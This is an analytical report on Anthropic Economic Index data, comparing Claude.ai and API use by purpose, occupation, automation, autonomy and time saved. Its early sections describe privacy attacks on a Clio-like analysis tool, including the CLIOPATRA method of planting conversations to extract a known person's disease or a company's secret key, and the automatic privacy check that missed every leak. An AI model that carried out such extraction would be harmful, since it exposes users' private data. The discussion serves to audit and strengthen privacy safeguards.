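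Liu and colleagues ran a small test of whether they could extract private information. They built sets of 100 invented conversations, with one sensitive medical conversation included in half of the sets, and tried to tell from the published descriptions which sets contained it. They measured the probability of ranking a set with the conversation above a set without it, which would be 0.50 by guessing. They scored 0.58 against their simplified copy of Clio and 0.53 against URANIA. Neither figure is far from guessing, which could mean that the copy leaked little or that the attack was weak.

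### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* describes a much stronger attack. Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz built a local copy of Anthropic's tool from its published description and did not attack the live system. Kairouz, who works at Google, also co-created URANIA. They assumed an outside attacker who knows a few facts about a person, can plant conversations among those the tool will analyse, and can read the published descriptions.

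The attack targeted 100 synthetic medical chats, which a language model wrote from invented patient records covering 47 diseases. The researchers mixed these chats with 1,000 real conversations from a public collection. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to find out the disease. In the worst case, the attack identified the disease in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision, meaning almost all its answers were right. A language model that guessed from the age, sex and symptom alone was right for about a fifth of those same patients.

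The 65% comes from a copy that ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Copies that ran on Claude leaked less, and even less as the number of conversations grew.

| Models in the copy | Conversations analysed | Symptoms known | Diseases extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

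The last row is the closest to how Anthropic uses the tool, but the January samples are ten times larger, and Anthropic set far higher minimum group sizes in January than the experiments did. The rate for samples as large as January's is probably below 2%, but nobody has measured it. The few answers in the last row were all correct, so those patients lost their privacy completely.

The most damaging result is that the automatic check meant to catch such leaks flagged none of the 163 group descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a disease. More than half got the top score of 5. The stated reason was that the descriptions contained no names or places, only common demographic facts and generic medical conditions. This is defensible under the scoring scale, since thousands of people may share an age, a sex and a cough. But Claude was scoring how identifiable the text was, and someone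 who already knows those facts about a neighbour can still infer the disease from the description.

In a smaller test of the risk to businesses, the researchers used 100 template requests for help with an app, each containing a company's name and a secret access key. They recovered the key in 56% of cases. The templates specified that the key should appear exactly as written, which made a leak more likely than in ordinary use.

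Differential privacy made the researchers' attack less accurate. Against URANIA running on Claude models with ε = 25, 48% of the attack's answers were right, compared with 100% against the copy of Anthropic's tool. An ε of 25 is a very loose privacy setting, which the researchers chose for comparison and would not recommend.

### The outside-access pilot and the Imperial College audit

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford psychology laboratory, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each wrote questions, tested them on public conversations, and received aggregated answers for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the tool and never gave the groups transcripts. Anthropic could review their work to protect user privacy and its own confidential information,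 check accuracy, and catch details that would help people break its rules. The groups were otherwise free to publish their findings.

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, along with its threat model, which describes the attacks and harms it wants to guard against. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available. Anthropic reports that they did not re-identify anyone and found no violation of the threat model.

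The Imperial team did link one group, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project. Many unrelated people had used the same software with Claude, and its distinctive wording had carried over into the group's description. Anthropic does not consider this a breach, because nobody could connect the project to a particular user. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, change how Claude writes descriptions, and run the team's method on future releases.

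The audit is good evidence about the data the team examined. Anthropic's staff had already read every group description and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, partly to hide ways around its safeguards. The result therefore applies to the tool and the human review together.

The audit does not directly test either January sample. Its data came from consumers on the Free, Pro and Max plans in 2026, so it is a reasonable guide to the Claude.ai sample from November 2025 but a poor one to the API sample. Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking it very unlikely that a company's private software could show up as the open-source project did. The first is that the studies used no Team, Enterprise or API data, which is not true of the January API clusters. The second is that a tool would need many unrelated users to appear at all. This protects API customers only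 if the minimum is a number of separate customers and is high enough.

### Whether anyone could plant conversations in practice

Anthropic's threat model includes planted conversations, which it judged possible but requiring effort "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic argues that an attacker would not know when to plant them or what the researchers were studying, because it publishes the sampling dates only after a study. The tool picks conversations at random from heavy traffic, so few planted ones would end up in the sample. Those would still have to land in the same group, reach the minimum group size, and pass both automatic and human review.

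*CLIOPATRA* replies that giving outsiders access changes who the attacker might be, since a researcher on a study, or someone who knows one, would know the study's design and could plant conversations to match. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher and a person who plants conversations separately, but did not consider one person who was both. The paper also disputes that the number of conversations needed is a barrier, citing Anthropic's own reporting on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. It argues that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most practical one.

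The criticism of the automatic review is right, because the review missed every leak it was given in testing. Human review may not be much of an obstacle either, since a version of the attack designed to produce innocent-looking descriptions worked almost as often on Claude models as the plain version (25% of targets against 26%). Keeping the questions secret also protects the Economic Index less than it would a one-off study, because the Index repeats many of its questions from one release to the next.

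Random sampling is a better defence. If Anthropic sampled 1% of conversations and an attacker needed 500 planted ones in the sample, the attacker would have to plant about 50,000, spread over many accounts. The target's own conversation would still have only a 1% chance of being sampled, and the attacker could not raise that chance. The attack is therefore a poor way to learn about one chosen person. Sampling protects less well against an attacker who targets many people and is willing to learn about any of them, a case that *CLIOPATRA* leaves to future work.

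To plant material in the January data, an attacker would have had to act by 20 November 2025, before Anthropic published the sampling dates. The attack works through written descriptions, so it threatens the request clusters far more than the counts of tasks and uses, which most comparisons between the two channels rely on. A private detail could still have entered a cluster description by accident. The 2024 tests suggest that this is rare for consumer chats, but Anthropic has published no equivalent test for API data.

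## What each channel is used for

### Work, coursework and personal use

Claude classified 74% of the API records as work, compared with 46% of the Claude.ai conversations. The other conversations were coursework (19%) and personal use (35%). In the January report, Anthropic doesn't split the other 26% of API records between coursework and personal use, though the dataset has a field for this distinction. Some of those records probably come from tutoring apps and other consumer products that run on Claude.

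Labelling mistakes can't easily explain a gap this wide. If work really made up 46% of both samples, Claude would have had to label about half of the non-work API records as work to arrive at 74%, even if it labelled every work record correctly.

The subject of a request is a poor guide to its purpose. Claude labelled 64% of the Claude.ai conversations in a cluster about software development as work. The rest, more than a third, were students' assignments and people's own projects. In a cluster about managing one's personal life, 17% still counted as work. The June 2026 report has similar cases among the things Claude produced in chat and in Cowork, a product for longer, multi-step tasks. Translations were 42% work and 44% personal. Plans and strategies were 44% work and 49% personal, and the personal ones included travel itineraries and workout schedules.

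The Claude.ai percentages are also averages over very different countries. Coursework's share of use is highest where GDP per person is lowest, while the share for personal use is highest in rich countries. Anthropic suggests several reasons, including that the free plan suits coursework better than heavy programming and that people in richer countries have more spare time and steadier internet access. If Claude.ai gained many users in poorer countries, its coursework share could rise even if existing users kept the same habits. The API data have no country breakdown, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the 74% varies in the same way.

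### Occupation groups

The O*NET matches show the work in more detail. The report gives one set of November shares in its first chapter and another in its second. A dash means the chapter's text gives no figure.

| Occupation group | Claude.ai, chapter 2 | API, chapter 2 | Claude.ai, chapter 1 | API, chapter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 36% | 52% | 34% | 46% |
| Office and administrative support | 8% | 15% | – | 13% |
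| Educational instruction and library | 16% | 4% | 15% | – |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 11% | 6% | – | – |

Computing is the largest group on both channels. Its share is larger on the API, which also has nearly twice the share of office work. Claude.ai has four times the share of education and nearly twice the share of arts and media. The arts and media share on Claude.ai grew between August and November, mainly through copyediting and fiction writing. These four groups make up 71% of Claude.ai use and 77% of API use. Much of the remaining Claude.ai use is divided among small groups such as healthcare and social services, in which people ask for advice on their own affairs.

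Education accounts for 16% of Claude.ai use and coursework for 19%, but the two categories only partly overlap. A student's request to fix a programming assignment counts as coursework but belongs to the computing group. The education group also includes work use, such as a teacher asking for a worksheet on fractions.

The API shares for education and the arts had hardly changed since August, when Appel and colleagues found shares of 3.6% and 5.2%. They also noted that many other groups had similar shares on both channels, and took this as a sign that what the model can do shapes its use more than the product around it does.

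Both channels differ far more from the US workforce than from each other. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the Economic Index data with official employment figures. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of US employment, but their share is roughly ten times as large in Claude.ai use and fifteen times as large in API use. Food preparation jobs make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

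### Why there are two figures for computing

Computing is 46% of API use in one chapter and 52% in the other, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the two chapters divide by different totals. In its dataset notes, Anthropic says the Claude.ai shares include only classified tasks, but it gives no matching definition for the API.

If *u* is the fraction of records without a label and *s* is a group's share of the labelled records, its share of all records is

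(1 − *u*)*s*

If chapter 1 uses all records and chapter 2 only the labelled ones, the computing figures imply that the unlabelled share, *u*, is about 6% on Claude.ai (1 − 34/36) and about 12% on the API (1 − 46/52). The other groups with two figures give similar answers, with education at 6% for Claude.ai (1 − 15/16) and office work at 13% for the API (1 − 13/15). Rounding makes this a loose test, since the office figures alone would fit anything from 7% to 19%.

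The August data lend a little support. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 1,909,132 queries with an O*NET task in that release, 50.5% of them from Claude.ai. If each August sample had a million records, about 4% of the Claude.ai records and 5.5% of the API records had no task. The API share was again higher, but the gap was smaller than the November figures imply.

All this is inferred from published percentages. It matters because the API's lead over Claude.ai in computing is 12 points on one set of figures and 16 on the other. The 16-point lead would be right if the unlabelled API records had the same mix of work as the rest, but 12 would be closer if few of them involved code. The chapter 1 figures are the right ones for measuring change over time, because Anthropic compares them with August's. Comparing chapter 2's 52% with August's 44% would suggest that computing's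 share of API use rose eight points, whereas Anthropic reports a rise of two.

### How concentrated each channel is

The ten most common O*NET tasks account for 32% of API records and 24% of Claude.ai conversations. The most common task on both channels is modifying software to correct errors, which makes up about 10% of API records and 6% of conversations. This task accounts for roughly half of the eight-point gap between the channels.

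Below the top ten, the channels look more alike. In the August data, Appel and colleagues found that the least-used 80% of tasks made up 12.7% of Claude.ai use and 10.5% of API use. They also calculated a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (every task has the same share) to 1 (one task accounts for all use), of 0.84 for Claude.ai and 0.86 for the API.

These numbers depend on how finely O*NET divides the work. It has several near-duplicate statements about programming, including two versions of the one about correcting errors in software. In August, Appel and colleagues added up seven statements about finding and fixing faults and got 13.3% of Claude.ai use, though none of the seven had more than 3.8% on its own. The 6% for November therefore probably understates how much debugging people do on Claude.ai, and the API's 10% may also be too low.

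Matching errors could have the opposite effect. Yin and Ogut describe a study in which Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared task shares from chat records with workers' survey responses. In the chat data, more than 15% of OpenAI chats were matched to editing written materials, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include that task. The top 5% of tasks made up 57% of use in the chat data, compared with 19% in the survey. If Claude also matches too many records to a few generic tasks, real use is less concentrated than the Index suggests. Yin and Ogut argue that such errors should affect both Claude channels similarly, because Anthropic labels them in the same way. That is reasonable, although a single API exchange offers less context than a whole conversation and might be harder to match to a specific task.

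The ten most common tasks on the API rose from 28% of records in August to 32% in November, while the top ten on Claude.ai rose from 23% to 24%. Anthropic interprets the API increase as a sign that the most valuable applications still generate outsized value even as models improve at other things. One or two large customers expanding a coding product could also explain the increase, which amounts to 40,000 records in the API sample.

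### What the API request clusters add

Office and administrative work rose by three points on the API between August and November, to 13%. Anthropic infers that businesses are increasingly using Claude to automate routine back-office work. As examples it lists five request clusters from the API sample:

- writing personalised sales emails to businesses that haven't asked for them (0.47%)
- analysing business emails and drafting replies (0.28%)
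- building and maintaining systems that process invoices (0.24%)
- sorting emails into preset categories (0.23%)
- managing calendars, meetings and appointments (0.16%)

Together these clusters make up 1.38% of the sample, or about 13,800 records. They show that this kind of work exists, but they cover only a small part of the office group, and some may not belong to it. Someone who builds an invoice system is probably programming, and O*NET lists sales work under a separate group. The clusters are also very narrow, and others may contain similar requests under another title, so a low percentage doesn't mean that email or scheduling is rare on the API.

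Appel and colleagues published the 15 largest clusters at the broadest level for August, which together covered about half of API traffic. Most of these clusters were about software. Debugging web applications and resolving technical problems each accounted for about 6%, and building and testing AI systems for around 5%. Marketing materials accounted for 4.7%, and processing business and recruitment data for 1.9%. This suggests that the typical API request in 2025 had more to do with code than with office email.

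### Coding moves towards the API

In February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24% in November, and 33% of use on the API. Anthropic attributes the fall on Claude.ai partly to coding moving to the API. Since August, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% on the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai. These are relative changes, so an 18% fall would take a share of 36% to about 30%.

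The March report also puts computing at 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February, compared with chapter 1's 34% for November. This apparent rise conflicts with the 18% fall, but the two shares probably have different bases, and Anthropic had also changed the edition of the occupation codes it used. The relative changes are safer to use because Anthropic calculated them as comparisons over time.

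Coding increased on the API, but the ten most common tasks did not make up a much larger share of its use, because Claude Code splits each job into many small requests that Claude labels as different tasks.

Some programmers surely did "migrate" from one channel to the other, by installing Claude Code instead of pasting code into a chat window. But coding's share of Claude.ai conversations can also fall without anyone switching. If 36 of 100 conversations were about code and new users added 22 about recipes and football, coding's share would fall from 36% to 29.5%, a relative fall of 18%, although nobody had stopped coding there. The samples are the same size regardless of total traffic, so they can't separate the two explanations.

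New users appear to have diluted the coding share. Anthropic reports that signups increased from around February and brought in more casual users. New users had 44% of their conversations about personal matters, compared with 38% for those who had joined a year earlier. Across the whole Claude.ai sample, personal use rose from 35% in November to 42% in February, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because of school holidays. Work therefore stayed at about 46% of all conversations, but its share of non-coursework conversations fell from 57% to 52%. An influx of casual users would have about that effect, and would also have lowered the coding share.

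Yin and Ogut prefer a similar explanation for the longer run of Claude.ai data. In their figures, computing's share rose from 28% in the first release to 36% in August 2025, and was 32% by February 2026. They think changes in who used Claude, and for what, explain these shifts better than changes in what AI can do, because the shifts coincided with product launches such as Claude Code.

Two other kinds of API work at least doubled their shares between November and February. One was sales and outreach, which includes researching potential business customers, adding to customer records and drafting cold emails. The other was trading, where Claude monitors markets or positions, proposes investments and keeps traders informed. Anthropic doesn't give their shares in the main text of the March report. They may still be small, since the November cluster for cold sales emails had a share of less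 than half a percent.

### Weekends

In the June 2026 data, personal use rises to nearly half of chat and Cowork conversations at weekends. Anthropic finds that people then use Claude less for business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks, and more for emotional support, medical questions and investments. The change is largest in high-income countries.

Personal use also rises at weekends on Claude Code and the API, from lower starting points. Claude Code users then work less on back-end architecture (the parts of a system that users don't see) and data storage, and more on games, AI agents and trading strategies.

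A company's email-sorting program has no weekly schedule of its own, so the weekend rise in the API's personal share means that part of the traffic must follow people's free time. Those people may be using a consumer app or writing software for fun. The share could rise without any increase in the number of personal requests if business requests fall when offices are closed.

### What an O*NET match does and does not show

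If a bus driver asks Claude what the low ferritin in his blood results means, Claude might match the conversation to a physician's task about discussing test results with patients. His question would then count toward the share of conversations assigned to healthcare practitioners.

The match is right about the kind of knowledge he wanted, but it doesn't show that Claude replaced any of a doctor's work. Without Claude, he might have phoned the surgery, so Claude may have spared a clinician a call. But he might instead have asked his sister or put the letter in a drawer. Claude's answer may also have worried him enough to book an appointment he wouldn't otherwise have made, which would have created work for a doctor.

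The same task can also appear on the API, for example if a clinic's software sends each patient's results to Claude and gets back a plain-language explanation for a nurse to check. Claude could give that record the same O*NET label as the bus driver's question, but here the explanation is part of the clinic's work. If the task had the same share on both channels, the two uses would look identical in the occupation figures.

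The use-case label distinguishes the bus driver's question, which is personal, from the clinic's request, which is work. For both channels, Anthropic's dataset includes the split between work, coursework and personal use within each O*NET task. Researchers measuring how much clinical work people do with Claude can therefore exclude personal questions, as long as the task is common enough to pass the privacy filter. The occupation shares in the table of four groups include all three kinds of use.

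Even people who use Claude at work often use it for tasks that belong to another occupation. In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' Claude usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing, and many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. When a manager has Claude tidy a spreadsheet or draft a notice, the task counts towards the occupation that usually does it.

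Programmers may be easier to recognise. People in computer and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of the survey's respondents, close to the share of Claude use that involves those jobs' tasks. The two percentages could still describe partly different people, since the share of use includes scripts written by biologists and excludes CVs drafted by programmers. The survey covered only people who use Claude through Anthropic's own products (Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code). There is no comparable check for the rest of the API. When a firm's program sends a request on a schedule, there may be no individual user whose occupation could match the task.

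## Delegating a task and delegating decisions

O*NET tasks describe what people use Claude for. Since the first Index report, Anthropic has also had Claude label how the user and the model divide the work. API customers delegate more of the work than Claude.ai users do, but fewer of the decisions.

### Five ways of working with Claude

Claude assigns each record to one of five modes, or to none if nothing fits. Anthropic groups the modes into automation and augmentation.

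| Mode | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Gives Claude a task to complete with minimal back-and-forth | "Translate this document" |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and comments on the results as needed | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on the task together with Claude | A speechwriter and Claude take turns reworking an opening |
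| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | A student asks whether her proof has a gap |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | A baker asks why bread needs salt |

The directive and feedback loop examples come from Anthropic's June 2026 report, and the others are invented.

Automation here means that the user wants a finished result and contributes little along the way, whether or not a program sent the request. Someone who types "write a limerick about my dentist" into Claude.ai, reads the result and closes the app has automated a task.

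Feedback loop and task iteration are hard to tell apart, even though the first counts as automation and the second as augmentation. The Leeds landlady who asked Claude to draft a letter and then to make it warmer did almost exactly what the feedback loop example describes. But "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" were among the words Anthropic found typical of tasks with a lot of task iteration in November. Claude could reasonably have put her letter in either group. The report's definitions don't specify how much a user has to contribute before feedback becomes collaboration.

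The labels also reflect only what happens in the transcript. If a lawyer asks for a draft contract, copies it into a word processor and spends the afternoon rewriting it, the transcript contains one request and one reply, so it looks directive.

### The gap in November 2025

Anthropic reports that 64% of API records were directive, versus 32% of Claude.ai conversations. About three-quarters of API records counted as automation, compared with 45% of Claude.ai conversations. Augmentation made up 52% of Claude.ai conversations, and the remaining 3% fit neither category.

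Subtracting the directive share from automation leaves the feedback loop, in which the user hands over a task and then comments on the result. It accounts for about 13% of Claude.ai conversations and roughly 11% of API transcripts. These shares are close, so the gap in automation comes from directive use, with API customers about twice as likely to hand over a task in one go.

Appel and colleagues consider this natural for software. A business supplies the context, Claude does the task, and the output goes straight to a customer or another program. They found the same pattern in August 2025, when automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of O*NET tasks on the API, compared with 47% on Claude.ai.

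The 97% may be somewhat too high, because they counted any mode hidden by the privacy filter as zero. Suppose a rare task had 20 directive records, 12 learning records and 12 task iteration records, and the filter removed any group smaller than 15. Augmentation would be more common, with 24 of the 44 records, but the published data would show only the 20 directive ones.

The gap doesn't seem to be due to easier tasks on the API. Anthropic found almost no relationship on either channel between automation and the level of education needed to understand a task's prompts, so API customers hand over demanding tasks about as readily as simple ones.

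### Claude.ai since January 2025

| Share of records | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai: automation | 41% | 49% | 45% | 44% |
| Claude.ai: augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% | 53% |
| Claude.ai: directive alone | 27% | 39% | 32% | – |
| API: automation | – | 77% | About 75% | Sharply lower |
| API: augmentation | – | 12% | – | Slightly higher |

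A dash marks a figure that Anthropic did not collect or did not report in the main text. The February percentages for Claude.ai come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which summarizes the March report and its tables.

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai. Appel and colleagues suggested that models might have become more likely to get things right the first time, or that users might have learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. By November, augmentation was ahead again, mainly because task iteration had increased. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude. It still sees a trend towards automation over the year, but a slower one than the August data suggested.

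The choice of labelling model may explain much of the August peak in automation. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7, which had labelled the previous release, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the whole fall from August to November, when Anthropic switched labelling models again. At 45%, automation would probably have remained behind augmentation, since it could have led only if at least a tenth of conversations fitted neither group.

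Anthropic notes that the November shift occurred broadly across types of work. This doesn't rule out a labelling effect, because a model that classifies conversations slightly differently would change the shares for every type of work. The evidence for the longer rise since January 2025 is stronger, because directive use still rose significantly when Appel and colleagues used the older model.

The data in the March report make it less likely that users learn to delegate. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were directive in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% for newer users, according to tables reproduced by Business Data Solutions. Anthropic takes this as evidence against its earlier suggestion that experienced users automate more. It cautions that early adopters may have differed from the start, and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data.

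The slight increase in augmentation in February came from validation and learning. Anthropic separately reports an increase in simple factual questions on Claude.ai, such as those about sports results and the weather. If Claude labels such questions as learning, which fits the definition, part of the increase in "collaborative" use comes from them.

### The fall in API automation

The API's automation share hardly changed between August and November. Anthropic reports that it "decreased sharply" in February 2026. The March report shows the fall in an appendix chart, but its main text gives neither a percentage nor a reason. *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, a trade press article from PPC Land, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

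Augmentation on the API rose only slightly, which is a useful clue because the shares for automation, augmentation and records that fit neither must add up to 100%. For example, if automation had fallen by 15 points and augmentation had risen by 3, the "neither" share would have risen by 12. That share was already about 11% on the API in August, compared with 4% on Claude.ai.

The most likely source of such records is Claude Code, which by February made up a large share of the sampled API traffic. When Claude Code works on a programming task, many of its calls contain only the result of the previous step, such as the contents of a file or an error from a test. No person is asking for anything at that point, so none of the five modes fits well. If this is the reason, the fall reflects a change in the kind of traffic rather than companies becoming much more collaborative. In the same report,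 Anthropic still describes API workflows as "far more likely to be directive".

### What AI autonomy measures

AI autonomy is Claude's rating, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), of how much decision-making the user leaves to it. Anthropic uses the request "Translate this paragraph into French" to explain how autonomy differs from automation. Automation is high because the user hands over the entire task, but autonomy is low because the paragraph largely determines the content of the translation, leaving Claude little to decide.

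People also delegate decisions without delegating the whole task. A novelist might spend forty messages working out a plot with Claude and accept most of its ideas about who betrays whom. This is task iteration, which counts as augmentation, even though Claude is making many of the important choices.

In the June 2026 data, calculations, translations, and questions and answers had the lowest autonomy ratings. Apps, websites, games and presentations had some of the highest. Anthropic describes high-autonomy tasks as requiring a choice among many possibilities. The rating therefore measures how open a task is, which can differ from how much depends on it. A bank that has Claude answer only "approve" or "refuse" to a loan application gives it two options, but the choice matters a great deal to the applicant.

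Anthropic hasn't always distinguished automation from autonomy. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues wrote that users were "entrusting Claude with more autonomy" and cited the rise in directive conversations as evidence. The January report describes autonomy as running "from active collaboration to full delegation", which describes automation equally well. The translation example shows the difference more clearly.

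The two measures also seem to capture different things, since longer-standing users hand over whole tasks less often than newer users but leave Claude about as many decisions. In the tables from Business Data Solutions, the automation modes add up to 49.8% of newer users' conversations in February and 41.5% of longer-standing users'. The two groups' average autonomy ratings were almost identical, at 3.42 and 3.40.

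The measures are somewhat related, however. In the November data, Anthropic found that countries with more Claude use per person had both less automation and lower autonomy.

### Why the more automated channel has lower autonomy

Claude.ai conversations had an average autonomy rating of 3.38 in November, according to PPC Land. Anthropic states that the API average was lower but doesn't give the figure in the main text of the January report. Anthropic also sorted O*NET tasks with at least 100 records by the years of schooling needed to understand their prompts. Autonomy was lower on the API at every level, and on Claude.ai it rose slightly as the schooling needed increased.

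Businesses often automate a task by making the decisions in advance, so automation doesn't necessarily mean giving Claude control. For example, a program that sends Claude thousands of support emails needs replies in a predictable form. The developer therefore chooses the categories, the format and how to handle unclear cases, and puts these instructions in the prompt. Claude can then work without supervision because the developer has already made most of the choices.

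People on Claude.ai, by contrast, often start with a vague request, see what Claude produces and work out what they want from there. A vague request leaves Claude more to decide, and the conversation that follows counts as augmentation.

The work on the two channels also differs at the same level of difficulty. Anthropic lists security analysis, testing and code review among the demanding tasks that are common on the API. Code review may involve fewer decisions than designing a program, because Claude is judging existing code, usually against known standards. Comparing the channels at equal years of schooling doesn't remove this difference.

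Some of the gap could also come from what counts as a record. A conversation about building an app includes choices about its purpose, layout and features, and Claude rates all of them together. If the same job goes through the API in pieces, most records contain one small step with little to decide. In the June 2026 data, whole Claude Code sessions had higher autonomy than chat and Cowork conversations, which fits this explanation.

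### Three hard cases

A company's program might send Claude scanned invoices and ask for the supplier, date and total in three fixed fields. This task is directive and has very low autonomy, so it fits the typical picture of API use. But an invoice may have two dates, one for the order and one for the delivery. Unless the template specifies which to use, Claude has to choose, and the company may never notice. The autonomy rating probably stays low even when Claude chooses, because one ambiguous date is a small part of the task.

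A request to "make a website for my bakery" is harder to classify. If the baker accepts the first version, the conversation is directive and has high autonomy, since Claude chose the layout, colours and wording. If she instead asks for nine changes, it becomes a feedback loop or task iteration, depending on how Claude interprets her comments. Claude makes almost all the decisions when responding to the first request, but almost none when asked to "make the header blue".

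On Claude.ai, the baker's conversation gets one autonomy rating, perhaps a 4 because of the choices Claude made in the first version. On the API, the same job would be ten records. If the first were rated 5 and the other nine 2, the average would be 2.3, even though Claude would have made the same decisions on both channels.

When a shop uses Claude for customer support, the user could be either the shop or its customer. Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is, whether she can change the delivery address and how to return a jumper. The shop has automated its customer service, and Anthropic treats support for payment and billing problems as an automated API workflow. But the customer is asking for information, which fits the definition of learning. Claude might label the records "directive" because of the shop's instructions in the prompt, or "learning" because of the customer's questions.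 Similar questions on Claude.ai would probably have counted as one learning conversation.

The assistant's autonomy depends mostly on what the shop allows. It has little to decide if it can only quote the returns policy, and more if it can offer refunds of up to £50 when it thinks a complaint is fair, even though the customer's request is the same.

### What a single exchange can hide

The main objection to the November comparison is that API use may look automated because Anthropic split the records into single exchanges. Task iteration takes several turns, so a single exchange can't show it. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds. If a company's writing tool sent the same rounds through the API, many of the records would look like simple instructions, such as "shorten the second paragraph" or "add a quote".

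Anthropic acknowledges that the single exchanges account for part of the difference between the channels, but doesn't estimate how much. A rough calculation shows the part could be large. In February, task iteration made up 24.5% of newer users' Claude.ai conversations and 28.2% of longer-standing users', according to Business Data Solutions, so about 26% overall. The November share was probably similar, because the later increase in augmentation came from other modes. If cutting conversations into single exchanges made all task iteration look directive, automation on Claude.ai would rise from 45% to about 71%, close to the API's 75%.

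That assumes the cut hides every trace of collaboration, which seems too strong. In November, Claude labelled roughly 11% of API records as feedback loops. A user can only comment on a result that already exists, so Claude must have seen signs of earlier work in those records, perhaps in turns that the application had sent again. It should therefore be able to recognise some task iteration in API records too.

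The sharp fall in February is further evidence that the format alone does not keep automation high. The automation share changed greatly in three months, while Anthropic was still analysing API traffic as separate calls. The mix of customers and products must therefore matter too, even if many of the new records fitted no mode.

The finding that automation dominated in 97% of tasks in August is harder to interpret. If splitting conversations into single exchanges hides iteration, it would do so in nearly every kind of task, which fits the data. But API requests come from software whatever the task, which would also produce this pattern. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by splitting a sample of Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and labelling each one, but it has not published such a test.

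The low level of augmentation on the API is harder to explain away. Even if all task iteration on Claude.ai were relabelled as directive, about 26% of conversations would still count as learning or validation. Appel and colleagues found that all three kinds of augmentation together made up only 12% of API transcripts. A question like "Why does my sourdough collapse?" is recognisable as a request for an explanation even in a single exchange, so splitting up conversations would not have hidden it.

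## Task length, time saved and success

Claude estimated that the average task in the API sample would take a competent professional less time than the average Claude.ai task, but it judged fewer of the API tasks successful.

### Average times and speedups

| Average per record | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Ratio of the two averages | About 12 | About 20 |
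| Time saved | About 2 hours 50 minutes | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Judged successful | 67% | 49% |

Anthropic publishes the times and the success rates, and the other two rows are calculated from the times. The speedup on Claude.ai is 186 minutes divided by 15, or 12.4. On the API it is 102 minutes divided by 5, or 20.4, but both times are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 18 to 23. The speedup is larger on the API, but the average Claude.ai conversation saves more minutes.

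A ratio of averages can differ a lot from an average of ratios. Suppose a clerk uses Claude for two tasks. Tidying a list takes 10 minutes alone and 5 with Claude, a speedup of 2. Summarising a long contract takes 6 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude, a speedup of 24. The average of the two speedups is 13. But the average time is 185 minutes alone and 10 minutes with Claude, and the ratio of those is 18.5. If *aᵢ* is the time alone for task *i* and *bᵢ* is the time with Claude, then

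Σ*aᵢ* / Σ*bᵢ* = Σ (*bᵢ* / Σ*b*) × (*aᵢ* / *bᵢ*)

The ratio of averages is therefore an average of the speedups, weighted by how long each task takes with Claude. It shows how much faster the clerk finishes all the work, while the average of ratios shows how much faster a typical task goes.

The "time with Claude" is also harder to interpret on the API. When a company's program sends invoices to Claude overnight, nobody spends time working with Claude. Claude still has to estimate a time, presumably for an imagined person who submits the same invoice and reads the result. The estimate almost certainly leaves out the weeks a developer may have spent building the program, because a single request contains no record of that work.

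### Checks on the time estimates

In earlier productivity research, Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on software jobs logged in Jira, a program for tracking work. METR (2026) cites the results in an exploratory study of its own staff's coding sessions. On a logarithmic scale, estimates by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that labelled the January data, had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for human estimates. Squaring these figures suggests that Claude's estimates accounted for a little over a fifth of the variation in the times, and human estimates for a little under half.

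Claude can therefore tell long software jobs from short ones, though less well than people can. The correlation doesn't show whether its estimates are too high or too low overall.

METR's own study covered 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of each session, counting failed work as zero. Because GPT-5 made the estimates, the study tests this method more than it tests Claude. METR calculated the time spent with AI from the transcripts, by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person had typed at least one message.

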